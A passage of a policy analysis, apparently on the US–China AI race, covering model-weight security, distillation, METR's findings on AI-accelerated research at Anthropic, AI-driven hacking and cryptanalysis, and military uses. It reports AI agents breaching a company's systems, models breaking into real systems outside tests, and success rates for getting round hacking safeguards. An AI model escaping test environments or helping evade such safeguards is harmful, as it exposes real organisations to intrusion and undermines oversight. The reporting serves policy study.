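If frontier models are as important to national power as advocates of racing believe, level 5 is the relevant security level. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach it and would need help from national security agencies. Strict security also slows research, because it allows fewer people and machines to handle the weights. In June 2026 Trump directed defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies on protecting frontier models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

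On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A recording could still reveal plans or research methods, so the alleged spying could be serious even if no weights were stolen.

In the other incident, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking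 its bug-bounty rules, but Cathedral disputed this.

Neither incident has a known connection to a foreign government. Both show that insiders and suppliers are real weaknesses, as RAND's researchers had warned. But companies usually guard weights more closely than payroll records, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether a state could steal a frontier model.

### Possible remedies

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the government had not responded to distillation by adding any Chinese company to the Entity List,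 which restricts American exports to listed companies.

Being on the list may not deter a company much. Z.AI has been on it since January 2025 for other reasons, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. McGuire doubts the United States can fully stop distillation and would instead cut Chinese laboratories off from the American compute they need for the rest of training and for serving customers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also calls for policy that links distillation to chip access.

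Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. A ban would help against resellers and customers within reach of American courts, but much less against engineers in Beijing. Congress would also have to define the offence narrowly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model and published a paper about it. A broad ban could make similar academic work illegal in the United States.

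Sharing information among American laboratories looks more promising, and the government promised in NSTM-4 to help with it. The same reseller networks often serve several Chinese companies, so one laboratory's discovery can help the others. Anthropic, for example, found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. However, resellers can open new accounts, and some sell saved conversations to laboratories that never contact the American company.

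Companies can also change their products. The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would harm honest customers whenever a company misidentified them. If 24,000 of about 10 million accounts were fraudulent, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones. Anthropic has instead restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, and warns on its support page that some legitimate software may need adjustment.

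The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model away from the public. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. But if a company restricts all its best models, fewer Americans benefit from them, and the company gives up much of the revenue that pays for the next ones.

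## Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead grow

Chip controls and action against distillation would protect the American lead by holding China back. The lead might also grow by itself, because American laboratories use the best models to build better ones. AI already seems to have sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. That widens the gap in capability, but it increases the lead in time only if China's laboratories cannot speed up in the same way.

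### How research feedback works

Research feedback occurs when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several forms it could take. AI could make pre-training more efficient, fine-tune its own weights, improve the software that connects it to other tools, or design better chips. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which could set off a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion".

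Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort. Economists often describe them with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's ability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures the returns. When ability doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last one. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down.

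In one version of this model, AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and *A* is the amount of research each chip can do. Ord shows that *r* then equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. The parameter *λ* is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they get in each other's way, while *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

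The values in the table are invented for illustration. The leader's first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and a follower with the same resources goes through the same stages 12 months later. At first the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Leader's advantage just under five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42 months | 1.5 times |
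| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 8 times |

The follower stays exactly 12 months behind in every row because each side's pace depends only on its own ability. Research feedback can therefore make a lead far more valuable without lengthening it.

Each cycle of the feedback loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. After four years their speed would be infinite. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential.

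The generation time also limits what a leader can do with a short lead. If it takes three and a half months to design, train and test a successor, a leader seven months ahead can complete only two generations before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. Some software changes take much less time, but a new generation of chips takes years.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility seriously, but they list his paper among what might be the strongest arguments against it. The gap between *λ* and *β*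 is an assumption of this kind, and it is hard to measure for fully automated research while people still do much of the work.

The argument for racing doesn't require an intelligence explosion, however. A leader whose progress doubled in speed for a year or two would gain a great deal even if the acceleration then stopped.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence of such an acceleration comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)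 points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

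The result depends on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, a pattern someone could see in the released models alone. But when METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. It suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores. For comparing countries, 1.4 may be more useful than 1.9, because China is competing with the whole American frontier and not only with Anthropic.

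METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is quite unsure of this number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting rapid progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

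People still direct the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but an increase in the chips Anthropic uses for experiments could have contributed. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have many more ideas to test. If research work and experiments both increased, crediting AI alone for the acceleration would be misleading.

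Outsiders cannot settle this question, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but the public cannot check this. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

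Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, though Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy. The explanation also suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect its head start to protect it if competitors learn its methods.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI, not from more compute or other resources.

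In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report estimating that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 using one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

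Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. She thought METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

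Anthropic wrote both filings for investors, who have reason to pay more for a company whose products improve themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or getting AI to build its successors, as the company's core business plan. In August, however, the company had publicly reported a lower figure than its private analysis suggested. Its announcements are therefore weak evidence in either direction, and METR's estimate deserves more weight.

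### How acceleration changes a lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sides make one unit of progress a month and the follower is seven months behind. If the leader is at 0, the follower is at −7. The leader then doubles its pace for 12 months and reaches 24.

If the follower continues at one unit a month, it reaches −7 + 12 = 5 after 12 months. The capability gap has then grown from 7 units to 24 − 5 = 19. The leader, moving at two units a month, was at 5 after 2.5 months, so its calendar lead is now 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 months.

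If the follower speeds up to a pace of 1.5, it reaches −7 + 18 = 11 after 12 months, and the capability gap is 24 − 11 = 13. The leader reached 11 after 5.5 months, so its calendar lead is 12 − 5.5 = 6.5 months. The capability gap is much larger than at the start, even though the calendar lead is shorter.

A follower might instead double its pace when it reaches the level at which the leader doubled its own. The follower reaches that level after seven months and gets to 10 after twelve. The leader was at 10 after five months, so the follower is seven months behind.

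| Follower's pace | Capability gap after 12 months | Calendar lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 19 | 9.5 months |
| Doubles to 2 after seven months | 14 | 7 months |
| Rises to 1.5 at once | 13 | 6.5 months |

The capability gap and the calendar lead can therefore move in opposite directions. A hawk could cite the gap in the bottom row to argue that America is pulling away, a sceptic could cite the calendar lead to argue that China is catching up, and each would be right by that measure. The capability gap matters more in a direct contest, such as between an attacker and a defender in a computer network. The calendar lead matters more to a government that wants to know how long it has to fix the flaws it finds in its software before a rival can find them too.

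The calendar lead is also slow to show an acceleration, so anyone watching only that measure would miss most of the first year of it. In the top row, the lead stays at seven months for the first seven months because the follower is still making the progress that the leader made at the old pace.

The example can help interpret what has happened since late 2025. If American developers had doubled their pace for a year while Chinese developers kept their old pace, a lead of seven months would have grown to nine and a half. The measured lead in released models is about six months. For the lead to shrink from seven months to six, Chinese developers would have had to advance at about 1.6 times their old pace, or about 1.3 times if American developers had sped up to only 1.4 times theirs. This inference is rough, because estimates of the lead differ by several months and METR's figure for Anthropic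 includes unreleased models. But it suggests that Chinese progress has accelerated too, and that research feedback has not yet lengthened the lead, measured in months.

There is less public evidence about research feedback at companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on research tasks, and Naam's comparison includes figures for Google's internal use of AI. These figures describe the tasks that agents complete, and nobody can convert them directly into a speed of progress. The evidence for Chinese laboratories is mostly indirect. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using Claude to build training environments and study new model designs. If true, this suggests that at least one Chinese laboratory gets some of its research feedback from American models.

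### What limits compounding

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra explains why. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the quality of the methods. Suppose each normally contributes half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If research work *L* and experiment compute *E* matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

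√(*L* × *E*)

and tripling it with the same *E* takes nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report that its internal models help them work about 12 times as fast, which is close to her estimate. But such reports are unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

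A tenfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the work that AI cannot yet do well. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where tasks other than coding are a strict bottleneck. If those tasks take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double output. By the same reasoning, AI can make researchers ten times as productive only if the work it cannot speed up takes at most a tenth of their time. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and researchers can partly avoid the bottleneck by choosing projects that need more code. But the choice of which experiments to run is hard to check automatically, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Either AI now helps with far more than coding, or extra chips and other causes explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

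This kind of bottleneck slows the leader first, and followers who reach it later may be able to see how the leader got past it. Ideas that are hard to find also slow the leader first. A laboratory may run hundreds of failed experiments before it discovers a good training method, but a competitor that learns the method from a published paper, a new employee or a spy can skip the failures. Lifland and colleagues expect that if American companies soon build an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

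Faster progress makes stolen knowledge lose its value sooner, though. If the leader has doubled its pace, a six-month-old recipe is as outdated as a year-old one used to be. A follower would have to steal more often to stay equally close in capability.

Public models also spread the benefits of AI-assisted research. Suppose an American laboratory uses a new model internally for four months and then releases it. A Chinese laboratory whose own models are seven months behind can then use assistants that are only four months behind, if it can get access. This may partly explain why Chinese progress seems to have accelerated. American companies could reduce the effect by using their best models internally for longer, but they need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute and has $131 billion on hand.

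Revenue can also help a lead grow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute to build better ones. By his figures, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Chinese laboratories can also earn money from their models, but export controls limit the chips they can buy with it.

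That shortage is the best reason to expect research feedback to lengthen the calendar lead eventually. Suppose two countries have equally good human researchers, but the follower has a seventh as much compute. Cotra's formula puts the follower's pace of discovery at 1/√7 of the leader's, or about 38%. If AI takes over the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips. The follower then has a seventh as many researchers and experiments, so its pace falls to a seventh of the leader's, or about 14%. China's large supply of talented engineers, one of its main strengths, would no longer make up for its lack of chips.

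The formula leaves out everything the follower learns from the leader, so it exaggerates the difference. Chinese laboratories have kept much closer than even the 38% suggests. But American companies are becoming more secretive about their methods, as Anthropic's redactions show. If AI does most of the research while China is still short of chips, Chinese laboratories may learn less from the leader when they most need to.

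## Cyber and military uses of a lead

The argument for racing also depends on a lead in models becoming national power. Hacking is the earliest test of this, because a new model can search a rival's software for flaws as soon as it works, while factories and armies take years to change. American models became far better at hacking in 2026, but Chinese models have followed about six months behind, and many organisations take longer than that to update their software.

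### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of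 the machine. Developers have since fixed all of these flaws.

Anthropic restricted the model because attackers could use the same ability, and the company did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous requests. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free usage. Since October, other security professionals have been able to apply for similar access.

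The announcement was good publicity for Anthropic, which also used it to argue that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. But evidence from outside the company supports its main claim. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the listing for a post about Firefox and Mythos in the *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*. That is more than 15 times the earlier monthly average. The figure shows that a well-run project can miss many flaws and remove them quickly with a better tool, but not how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited, or how much of the increase came from engineers spending more time on the work.

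UK AISI's tests also showed that Anthropic was alone at this level only briefly. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, matched the first version's three out of ten. Chinese developers took longer, and in July Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts.

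In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter with a similar warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Unlike the intelligence agencies, many of the signatories sell AI or security products.

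China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, expressed the same concern in September. China's position is more awkward, because all of Glasswing's launch partners are American. Chinese users also benefit when the partners repair Linux or Firefox, because everyone gets those fixes. But the project does little for software that only Chinese organisations use, and an American agency with a similar model could search that software for flaws.

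### The December test of OpenAI's models

By December, models could break into much better-protected networks, at least in simulations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers analysed likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

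Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, so luck does not explain the result. But three conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- No security team was watching the network.
- OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers face.

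The absence of defenders may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in September tests the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The model also could not break into fully hardened targets. A company with an alert security team would therefore have a much better chance than Zero Energy did. But many companies have no such team, and at $168 an attempt, an attacker could try a thousand of them for less than one expert's annual salary.

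Astra's safeguards matter mainly for criminals, since the US government could get a version without them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and could ban the user first.

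AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's highest level of concern about hacking. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's finding on hardened targets is evidence against the rating, but its test came earlier and did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

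During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also broke into real systems outside the tests, usually through basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

### Whether a lead favours attack or defence

A country with the best model can find flaws in its own software before a rival does. That protects only the systems whose owners install the fixes in time. Suppose the rival can find the same flaw *L* months later, developers need *f* months to publish a fix, and half the remaining systems install it every *h* months. The share still exposed when the rival finds the flaw is then

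2^(−(*L* − *f*)/*h*)

The table uses invented values of *h* and assumes that the fix takes one month.

| Time for half the systems to update | Exposed after a 6-month lead | Exposed after a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.05% |
| 6 months | 56% | 28% |
| 24 months | 87% | 73% |

Web browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so they are like the top row. Hospital equipment and power station machinery are closer to the bottom row, because their operators cannot easily interrupt service or risk a faulty update. For these systems, doubling the lead from 6 to 12 months would help less than getting operators to update as fast as those in the middle row.

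Even these figures are too optimistic where developers publish their fixes. A rival can then learn about a flaw by studying the fix instead of having to find the flaw independently, so anyone who is slow to update is in danger almost immediately.

The leader can also keep a flaw secret and use it to spy on the rival. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. Secrecy gives the leader an advantage until the rival finds the flaw, and any stolen information may stay valuable for years afterwards. But secrecy also leaves the leader's own users exposed if they run the same software.

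British officials' observations suggest that defenders benefited first. Martin reported in September that developers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. In November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux's developers had fixed over 1,000 in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The fixes may be one reason attacks had not yet increased, but attackers may also have needed time to adopt the new tools.

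Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and that every weakness they exploited was already known. An American lead at the frontier gives little protection against such attacks, because the attackers don't need frontier models.

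Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to keep helping attackers more than defenders because attackers can use it more freely. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital that lets an agent defend its network risks the agent shutting down something that keeps patients alive. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Any country can follow that advice, whether or not it leads in AI.

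A lead of several months in frontier AI helps a country defend software that is updated quickly and attack software that isn't, and the United States has plenty of both.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption differs from ordinary software because a fix cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. An intelligence service can store encrypted traffic for years and read it once someone finds a way to break the encryption.

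Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical operations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Nobody has proved that reversing them is hard, but cryptographers trust them because many clever people have tried and failed. A large enough quantum computer could reverse some of them, so governments and companies have begun to move to "post-quantum" methods based on other mathematical problems.

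AI started to produce serious results in cryptanalysis in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped researchers greatly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published further results on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie many post-quantum methods. The attack it described would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

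More worryingly, the US government announced two days later that AI companies had told it of discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

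The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

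Accounts of the request still conflict. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA rejected the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

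VandeHei also reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough compute. This fits their assurance that there is no immediate threat, since a possible attack may still be very expensive. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders cannot judge how close the companies are to doing so, because neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems.

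Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but argues that people can trust encryption only if researchers keep trying to break it. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article, published in Fortune, discloses.

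The best argument for a pause is that a discovery cannot be stolen before it is made. But a pause would gain only limited time. The companies found the weaknesses in the second half of 2026. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind in this field and have enough compute, they could find them in the first half of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Most organisations will take much longer, since American standards officials had planned to allow the older methods until 2035. A pause would also leave defenders unsure which systems to replace first.

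Cryptographers disagree about how good AI will get at breaking codes. In July, Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at it, because many new methods still needed testing. By October he was much more pessimistic. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier is more optimistic than Green because cryptographers usually build in large safety margins.

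If Green is right, even a short lead in AI could give one country's spies years of a rival's stored secrets. That benefit would last much longer than access to a flaw that the rival can fix.

### How armed forces use frontier models

The Pentagon has brought frontier models into its daily work. In 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Public accounts do not establish what Claude did or whether it made any difference.

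These arrangements depend on companies' consent, so a country's lead in AI models does not automatically extend to its armed forces. The same month, the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic because the company would not lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Evidence of Chinese military use comes mainly from research papers and procurement documents. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours, but these figures don't measure the quality of the assessments.

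Chinese spies have also used American models directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. An advisory that NSA (2026) joined in October describes hackers linked to the Chinese government combining automated and manual methods, though the automation may not have involved frontier AI.

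ChatBIT's developers built on a model already well behind the frontier. An army with last year's model and good data may summarise reports or sort images better than one with this year's model and no way to connect it to its radios and maps. A six-month lead would matter more if models improved so fast that plans or weapons based on older models regularly lost to those based on newer ones. No public evidence from recent operations shows this yet.

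### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether better AI could overturn the military balance. A country deters a nuclear attack by ensuring that some of its weapons would survive and reach the attacker, so it hides them in submarines or moves them around on trucks. Rendall and colleagues describe some analysts' worry that very advanced AI could find and destroy these weapons, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

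A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has eight submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all eight only 43% of the time, and a single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Even if the chance of destroying each submarine rises to 99%, the strike fails 8% of the time. Missile defence is harder still, since a system with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 100.

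The chances of detecting each submarine may not be independent, because a new detection method that works on one may work on all of the same design. The attacker's odds would then depend mostly on whether the method works at all, which the attacker could hardly find out in advance without revealing the method.

The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Physics partly supports this view. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies rely heavily on sound to find submarines, and a submarine's crew can mask that sound or imitate it with decoys. A missile truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. Better AI would help the attacker combine faint signals from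 many sensors, but the defender could respond with more trucks, decoys and tunnels.

The time needed to deploy new technology also supports Fearon's argument. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. An AI could design an excellent sensor network in a week, but somebody would have to build thousands of sensors and put them in the sea or in orbit. That would probably take years, and the rival would notice. A lead of six months, or even two years, is short by comparison.

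Cyberattacks are an exception, because they don't require new factories. An attacker might disrupt the communications that carry a launch order without finding any submarines. Nuclear command systems are isolated and closely guarded, so a network like Zero Energy is a poor guide to them. Still, this is how a lead of months could plausibly weaken a nuclear deterrent, and it deserves more concern than a sudden ability to detect submarines underwater.

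A state may act on its fears even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who expect a disarming strike might be quicker to launch in a crisis. A weaker country could also be tempted to automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The United States and China have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but the pledge doesn't make their submarines harder to find. Because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, two governments could each enter a crisis convinced that they had the advantage.

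### Russia, Iran and North Korea

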